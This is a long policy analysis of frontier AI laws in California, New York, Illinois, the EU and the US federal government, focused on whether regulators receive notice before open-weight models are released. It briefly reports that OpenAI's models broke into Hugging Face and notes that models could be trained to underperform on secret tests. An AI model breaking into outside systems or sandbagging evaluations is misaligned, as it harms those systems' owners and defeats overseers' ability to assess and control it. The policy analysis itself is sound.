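Before SB 53, California considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required frontier companies to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, to undergo annual outside audits, and to be able to shut a model down with a "kill switch". None of these duties involved notifying the state before a release, though an auditor might have learned of an upcoming model.

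Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047 and called the concerns behind it hypothetical. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The same objection applies to SB 53, which also covers only models above a very high compute threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach.

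After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The law firm Fisher Phillips summarizes the report's central idea as "trust but verify", relying mainly on transparency. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around the group's recommendations. A draft from that summer still included annual outside audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not. By September, another Assembly analysis described the bill as "a very light-touch approach". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

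*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that lawmakers who act before they have enough evidence may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure is meant to provide that evidence. Developers know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to publish the evidence and keeps some power to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

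This is a good argument for learning about AI in general. Officials who read a year of transparency reports should be able to write better rules, and a company that has to publish its risk assessments has a reason to do them properly. The argument also holds fairly well for hosted models, which a developer can still fix after critics find a problem.

The case for reporting at release is much weaker for open-weight models. A report published with the weights may help officials prepare for the next model, but it gives them no chance to influence this release or to warn a hospital or power company before attackers can download the model. The usual reasons for preferring disclosure, such as low cost and flexibility, are not reasons to wait until release. A developer already has to write the report, so sending it to the state two weeks earlier would take little extra work, though it would delay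 a model that was otherwise ready for release. California could keep the early copy confidential, as it already does with the internal-use summaries.

### Plans to strengthen the law

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), directing officials to study independent checks of transparency reports and a broader definition of reportable incidents. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order also revived the kill switch Newsom had rejected two years before. Newsom did not ask for notice before release in the order.

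The resulting recommendations came out in November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A shutdown order would work on a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not on copies that people had already downloaded. Independent testing could be more useful for advance warning, because testers would see a model while it was still private. To warn of an open-weight release, the testers would have to ask how the company planned to release the model and tell the state in time.

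Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations, and Newsom said on December 1 that he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing. According to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026), Newsom would like the legislature to pass the bills in a special session so that they take effect immediately. That decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown powers.

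## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York passed a stricter law than California's, then replaced most of it with a close copy of California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, but only on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike California's law, it requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the state, identifying the company but not its upcoming releases, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

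### The version signed in December 2025

The first version of the RAISE Act required a large developer to write and publish a "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model, and to send a redacted copy to two state bodies. It also banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the protocol as similar to the safety framework in the amended law, though the framework emphasizes assessing and reducing risk more.

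New York would therefore have received a document before deployment, whereas California does not. But the protocol described a company's general precautions, not its release plans. The law also set no minimum notice period, so a developer could have sent the protocol on the morning it published the weights.

The first version also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to gain much of its ability with far less computing. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The amended law drops this clause and counts only the operations used to train and modify the model itself, so a distilled model that took fewer than 10^26 operations is exempt, however capable the larger model was. This significantly weakens advance warning, because people can run small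 models on their own hardware and developers of open-weight models have good reason to make them.

The two versions also treat leaks differently. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version counted theft, "inadvertent release" or escape of a model's weights as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law follows California and counts unauthorized access to weights as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Neither version treats deliberate publication as an incident.

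### What the amendment changed

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article. The law firm Alston & Bird gave March 19, 2026 as the first version's effective date, so that version was apparently in force for eight days.

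| | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Due before deployment | Safety protocol, published and sent to the state | Disclosure statement on file; transparency report by the day of release |
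| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and the state homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' transparency reports and safety frameworks identical, so developers can also publish New York's report when they release the weights.

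New York improved on California's confidential summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its own models. Large developers must send these summaries to the new office every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas developers in California can choose another schedule themselves. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, also lets the office share the summaries with other government bodies, which California's law doesn't expressly allow its office to do. Neither state requires developers to mention a planned release in the summaries.

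All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having enough information to reasonably believe, that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. The attorney general can sue large developers that miss the deadline, make false statements about catastrophic risk, or fail to publish or send a required document or follow their own framework.

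### A filing about the company

The disclosure statement is the closest thing in New York's law to a licence, because a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current one. As the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out, it must contain:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
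- the addresses of its main place of business and of its New York offices;
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one, anyone who owns at least 50%;
- the names and contact details of three people who will answer the government's questions.

A company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the frontier model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. It must also pay a share of the office's costs.

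None of the four items concerns a model. Suppose a company registers in December 2026 and publishes the weights of three new models over the next two years. If its owners, addresses and contacts stay the same, it has nothing to update, and the office learns of each release when everyone else does. The renewal on a transfer of ownership does not provide advance warning either. A developer that publishes weights normally keeps its rights in the model and licenses it to others, so it would have a strong argument that it had not transferred ownership.

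The filing makes more sense as a way to find, fund and supervise companies than as advance warning, but it can still help with warning in two ways. An official who hears a rumour about a release knows whom to call. A first filing from a large company that is new to the field also suggests it has trained a frontier model or is about to, since companies without one do not have to register.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives the statements. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and companies have until January 1 to register. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that DIGIT's first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, was appointed deputy director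 in September. The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 and was still hiring for it. Even if DIGIT received a notice, it would probably have to ask someone else to test the model, which would delay its response.

### Whether the office could require notice of a release

DIGIT has two powers that it might use to require notice of a planned open-weight release. It controls the contents of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". It can also make rules. Under the law, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples listed, which are expressly not exhaustive, include sharing plans and sending safety frameworks to the office.

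The powers would work best together. DIGIT could adopt a rule that adds planned weight releases to the disclosure statement and requires an update at least 30 days before publication. A new plan would then be a material change to the reported information, and a company that deployed the model without updating its statement would break the law. The rule would create a true notification duty for open-weight models without a new statute.

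A developer could challenge the rule by arguing that the legislature had already decided when companies must reveal a new model, because it allowed them to publish the transparency report on the day of release. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions because the health council that issued them had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. DIGIT could reasonably answer that a confidential notice is different from a public report, and that the Act's findings call for giving the government "timely and accurate information". The explicit reference to additional reporting also gives DIGIT a much firmer basis than a general power to carry out the law. Such a rule would probably have a fair chance in court, but DIGIT does not appear to have proposed one.

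Enforcement would also be weak. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a proper statement. A company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The attorney general might also be able to seek up to $1 million for failure to send a required document. The Act gives neither the office nor the attorney general express power to delay a release.

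The law's sponsors are now seeking stronger powers through legislation instead. In late October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would:

- cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, so that well-funded developers with no public product would not escape;
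- require reports within 72 hours of a significant increase in a model's risk;
- have examiners licensed by the state check companies' safety practices;
- let DIGIT limit the computing a company uses for training, and let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York.

The 72-hour report resembles the one-week report that Chaudhry asked BIS to require in 2024, and it too could arrive before a release. But a developer that discovered a dangerous capability the day before publication could publish first and report two days later. The court order would give New York's law its first means of stopping a release, though the attorney general would have to learn of the planned release and get the order before the weights went online.

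### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), large developers must send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and report critical incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The maximum penalties match New York's.

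The main addition is an annual audit. From January 1, 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a step from relying on developers' own reports to independent verification.

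An auditor could learn about a coming release if the audit happened at the right time, since checking how a company reviews its models may involve seeing one that is still private. If a developer takes three months between finishing a model and publishing its weights, an audit on a fixed date each year has about a one-in-four chance of falling in that period. When it does, an average of six weeks would remain before publication, minus the time the auditor takes to write up the findings. If a developer trained and released a model between two audits, the auditor would not see it until after its release.

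A further obstacle is that the audit checks whether the company complies with the law, and a plan to publish weights is not a violation. An auditor who saw such a plan would have no obvious reason to include it in the findings, let alone contact the state about it.

Audits can still influence open-weight releases indirectly. A company might promise in its safety framework to test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights. Under California's law, outsiders would struggle to discover that it had skipped the test. An Illinois auditor could check the records, and a company that expected this would be more likely to run the test. The release would then be more careful, but the state would not learn of it any earlier.

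### The federal effort to override state laws

On December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws. Spangler reports that the order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state laws inconsistent with it. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so either the task force has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or Congress has to override it.

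Members of Congress have drafted two such measures. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The negotiators were already disputing how far the bill should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Congress does not appear to have passed either measure by early December, and the New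 York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect on January 1.

The White House argues that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation. This objection is weaker against these three laws than against state AI laws in general, because they share a template and a company can use much the same framework and report for all of them. It still partly applies because a developer must send similar summaries to three agencies and meet two different incident deadlines.

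An override would do little to reduce advance warning of open-weight releases, because none of the three laws currently requires a developer to give notice before it publishes weights. The larger loss would be New York's option to add that requirement by rule.

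## The European Union's two-week notification rule

Unlike the three American state laws, the EU's AI Act requires a developer to tell a regulator about a particular model, usually well before release. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks after the model passes a threshold of training compute or the developer learns that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of an open-weight model months before anyone can download it, but the developer does not have to say that the weights will be open.

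### What makes a notice due

The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed theirs.

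Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has those capabilities if training it takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this threshold as the only trigger for a notice about a newly trained model until the Commission adopts others. Until then, a developer that trained a frontier model with 8 × 10^24 operations would not have to file a notice.

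The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But it has to know about the model first, so designation gives no early warning.

### Why the clock starts in training

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112* in the Act's preamble notes that developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the requirement, because they book their computing in advance. In its guidelines, the Commission tells developers to estimate the total computing before the main training run begins.

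Suppose a developer plans a model with 500 billion parameters and will train it on 12 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The guidelines give a rule of thumb for some large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Here that comes to 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer finishes this estimate on February 15, 2027, starts training on March 1 and performs a steady 4 × 10^23 operations a day. The run passes 10^25 operations on March 26, after 25 days. It ends on May 30, after 90 days, and the developer publishes the weights the same day.

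The two-week period starts with the February 15 estimate, so the Commission must have the notice by March 1. The date the run passes 10^25 matters only if the developer did not foresee it, perhaps because it had planned a smaller run and kept extending it.

| When the developer learns that the model will pass 10^25 | Notice due by | Weights published | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 15, from its estimate | March 1 | May 30 | 90 days |
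| March 26, as the run passes 10^25 | April 9 | May 30 | 51 days |
| March 26, in a run that ends three days later | April 9 | March 29 | −11 days |

Most developers would also spend some weeks testing the finished model, which would lengthen each of these lead times. The negative figure is unlikely but could arise if a developer finished its main run just below the threshold, crossed it during final fine-tuning and published within days. The words "without delay" give the Commission a good argument that such a developer should have filed at once, but the weights would already be online by the time the Commission made it.

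A developer could argue that it owes no notice before release. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. But if the duty began only at release, the Act's reference to a requirement that "will be met" would have almost no purpose. Under the guidelines, the duty begins before release, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

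### No question about the weights

A notice has to show that the model meets the requirement. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it should include the estimated training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the developer estimated it. According to the guidelines, developers file through EU SEND, a confidential online platform.

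Neither item shows when the developer will release the model or whether it will publish the weights. This omission is odd given that Recital 112 calls early notice especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance is harder to secure after release.

The Commission can ask a developer whether it plans to release a model's weights. Its guidelines encourage informal contact with developers during training, and since August 2026 it has also had the power to demand information. BIS could have added a similar question to its quarterly survey, but the Commission is better placed to follow up because each notice concerns a single model and can arrive before training begins. In the example above, an official who wrote to the developer on March 2 would have 89 days to get an answer and act on it, though the developer might honestly reply that it had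 not decided.

A developer that decided to publish a model's weights after notifying the Commission would not have to notify it again. Under the guidelines, everything a developer does with a model after the main training run begins is part of the same life cycle. A company could notify the Commission in March, offer the model through its own servers in July and publish the weights in December, all under the March notice.

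### Why open-weight models are not exempt

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties. They need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model without payment. Many open-weight models would not qualify, because their licences limit use to research or require large companies to seek separate permission.

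None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models in this class must notify. Lawmakers waived some paperwork for open models because an open release already gives the public much of the same information, but publishing the weights of a model that can help someone attack a power grid also makes the attack easier.

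The Act treats free and paid supply alike, so a developer cannot avoid it by giving its model away. Uploading a model to a public repository for the first time counts as placing it on the market if the developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

People who download an open-weight model and train it further rarely have to notify the Commission. The guidelines make them responsible for the modified version only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so it would not usually require notification.

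### Arguing against the classification

A developer whose model passes 10^25 floating-point operations in training may argue in the notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The guidelines invite developers to support this with benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished, and strongly advise them to describe the model's size, design and training data.

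The developer carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on safeguards, because under the guidelines a model with dangerous capabilities poses a systemic risk even if its developer has taken measures to reduce that risk. Executive Order 14110 took the same approach to safeguards.

This route may become more useful to open-weight developers over time. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, so the standard rises as those models improve, and open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones. But even if the Commission accepts a developer's argument, the developer has already told it about the model. The developer then avoids the later duties to evaluate and secure the model, but must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

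### When the safety report arrives

The notice contains almost no information about danger. Developers give a fuller account if they sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. The code sets out two documents for developers that sign.

The first is a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces risks across its models. A signatory must approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The signatory then has five business days to give a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office should therefore have the framework about a week before release at the latest.

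The second document, the Model Report, covers the model itself. It must contain the results of safety tests, the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, any reports from outside evaluators, and a description of the versions the developer will release. It must also explain how the safeguards suit the way the developer will distribute the model, which would be hard to do without revealing that the weights will be open. This document is the most likely to contain what officials need to know, but it is due only "by the time" the model goes on the market.

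A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. In the example, the Commission would learn by March 1 that a large model was coming, but might not see the complete test results until about June 18, nearly three weeks after the weights went online. The delay defeats much of the report's purpose for an open-weight release.

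The Code handles a staged release somewhat better than the notice does. A signatory must update its report if its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and a case that relied on filters running on the company's servers would no longer hold once the weights were published. If publication counts as a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the update before publishing. But it still has five business days to share the update, so the AI Office could receive it after the release.

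All this binds only companies that sign the Code. By January 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All four have published the weights of major models. The duty to notify still applies to companies outside the Code, and they must explain to the AI Office how else they comply. The Commission warns in its guidelines that these companies may face more requests for information and access.

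### A low threshold and rough estimates

One objection to the 10^25 threshold is that it is too low. At the prices Heim and Koessler used for 2024, the computing for a training run of that size would cost about $7 million, and a model can exceed the threshold while remaining well behind the best models. Its developer then takes on duties that lawmakers meant for developers of frontier models.

The Commission's answer is partly to let developers contest the classification, and it will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold when they do. It can also change the threshold, which its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as "currently under review". For advance warning, there is a strong case for keeping the current threshold, because a notice takes a developer very little effort and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed the model in the example.

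The estimates are also uncertain. The guidelines accept any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith estimate 8 × 10^24 for a model that actually takes 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The guidelines require developers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring actual use and to notify if the total exceeds it or is going to.

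In general, all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities counts toward the threshold. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. Computing for safety testing and failed experiments does not count. Neither does the computing used to train a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one, so a capable distilled model can stay below the threshold, as it can in New York.

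### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and companies already training or planning a covered model had until August 16 to notify. The Commission could not issue fines until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a company that fails to notify up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Lawmakers amended the AI Act that summer through a package called the Digital Omnibus. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers its changes "more cosmetic than real". The package postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's consolidated text of July 27 shows no change to Article 52.

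The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about how they evaluate and secure those models. On September 1, the Commission confirmed that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Neither account mentions a penalty for failing to notify.

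It is harder to establish how many notices the Commission has received. Its guidance pages explain how to file one but give no total. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A complete list would let outsiders check whether a large open-weight model was missing.

The Commission's capacity to use the notices is also in doubt. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By September 11, a Commission spokesman was telling reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could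 restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

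## Executive Order 14409 and the exemption of open models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about 16 months after he revoked Biden's reporting order. It invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, and it selects those models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, not by training compute. Participation is voluntary, so the order creates no notification duty. The order treats open-weight and closed models alike, but the framework the White House completed two months later to implement it excludes open-weight models.

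### What section 3 offers developers

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a test and a procedure, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The test is a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities", which broadly means finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.

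The procedure is a voluntary framework that lets a developer:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

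The order also includes a plan for using the warning. Section 2 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it. Biden's order, by contrast, used the Defense Production Act to compel reports.

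The clause does not mention notices, so it leaves BIS's power to survey developers untouched.

### When the 30 days end

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so any time between that release and the public one adds to the government's lead time. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could give the government much less time and still follow the order. The table shows three schedules that the order would allow for a model whose developer intends to publish the weights.

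| Government access begins | Partners get the model | Weights published | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | October 1 | October 31 | 60 days |
| September 1 | No partner stage | October 1 | 30 days |
| September 1 | September 6 | September 13 | 12 days |

The partner stage would be especially useful before an open-weight release. A bank could use the model to find flaws in its own software and fix them while the developer still controlled access. Once the weights were online, attackers could use the model to search for the same flaws without the developer's filters or monitoring.

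Press accounts of the later framework mostly describe the 30 days as a period before release, without distinguishing partner release from public release. If the framework counts back from public release rather than partner release, the partner stage would have to fit within the 30 days, and the first schedule would lose half its lead time.

### From 90 days to 30

In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reported that the White House's motives were to avoid the political fallout from an AI-enabled cyberattack and to learn whether new models could help the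 Pentagon and intelligence agencies conduct attacks of their own.

A draft from later that month set the window at 90 days, but accounts differ on whether that was a minimum or a maximum. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described access "at least 90 days before public release", with certain critical infrastructure providers also getting the model. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, describes the window as up to 90 days before release to partners, which a developer could satisfy with a week's notice.

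Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some in industry had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, but the signed order specified 30.

The case for a long window was that defenders needed time to fix their systems, because Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit software flaws with unprecedented speed. Companies worried that the voluntary system would later become mandatory, along with whatever waiting period it set. Waiting also costs a developer sales and gives competitors time to catch up.

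Suppose an agency needs 25 days to respond, as in the example at the start, and the developer uses the whole window with no partner stage. A 90-day window would leave 65 days to spare, and a 30-day window would leave 5. With the industry's 14-day window, the weights would be online 11 days before the agency was ready. That would have removed much of the review's practical value, though officials might still have had time to issue a general warning.

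Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He thought the order was otherwise nearly unchanged, since the government still decides which models are covered and helps choose who sees them early.

### Capability as a trigger

A cyber benchmark would catch models that the compute thresholds in the American state laws miss, such as most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, if they were good enough at hacking. It would also catch a small model distilled from a larger one, because it measures what the model can do regardless of how the developer made it.

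A trigger based on benchmark scores works later than one based on planned compute, because developers can't run a benchmark until they have a model to test. The order partly makes up for this by letting developers ask about models still under development. But an early version may score well below the finished one, especially if the developer adds training in computer security near the end.

The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Biden's order covered both dangers.

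Secrecy creates a further problem. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that both the tests and the threshold are classified, and that officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore have to contact the government to find out whether its model meets the threshold. This hardly matters to OpenAI or Anthropic, which talk to officials regularly, but a new company with an unexpectedly capable model might never ask.

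Publishing the tests would let developers train their models to do well or badly on them, and might show attackers which methods worry the NSA. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review. Heim and Koessler similarly advise using compute as a first filter, followed by closer tests. A public screen would also let open-weight developers check their models against it before publishing them.

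### The August framework

The White House finished the framework by August 1 and discussed it with companies on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the discussion, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration has not published the framework, so most of what the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed people briefed on it.

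Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. In the Wall Street Journal, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported the same exemption for American companies. Officials told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would also be outside the testing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Because several outlets agree, the exemption is well established, though its exact wording is not.

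The government loses very little through the clause about released models, because it could not recall them anyway. The exclusion is the important provision for advance warning, because it removes the review in the weeks before release, when officials could still act.

The framework apparently does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar's sources expected the review to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best current models, the standard rises as those models improve. An open-weight model that matched a covered model from the previous year could fall below the standard and still give attackers abilities they could not download before. Open-weight releases would need a fixed standard, because the new abilities they give users matter more than how they compare with the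 best models.

It is also unclear how officials would treat a model that a developer first hosts and later releases with open weights. A developer could submit a closed model for review, offer it through its own servers, and publish the weights six months later. None of the news reports mentions a second review at that point.

According to Axios, the framework limits employees' access to the model during the review. The model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. These rules make sense for a company that intends to keep its weights secret permanently, but less sense for one that will post them online a month later, which may be one practical reason for leaving open models out.

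Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results but leaves less time to act on them. Accepting this tradeoff is more reasonable for a hosted model than for an open-weight one.

### Plans to add open models

At the August 4 meeting, officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) in the Daily Signal.

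About a week later, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, WIRED reported that a White House official expected the framework to include open models within months. These models would face testing before release once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

That would be a fixed standard, much better for open-weight releases than "state-of-the-art". But its value depends on when the change takes effect. If officials wait until an open model demonstrates this level of capability, the first such model will already be on people's computers. Officials would have to write the rule in advance and tell open-weight developers how to recognize a model approaching that level.

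The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models by less than a year. Mythos was already alarming officials in May 2026, so if that estimate holds, an open-weight equivalent would arrive by about May 2027.

As of early December 2026, almost four months after WIRED's report, the administration does not appear to have added open models. In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers among the questions the administration had not resolved.

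### The case for the exemption

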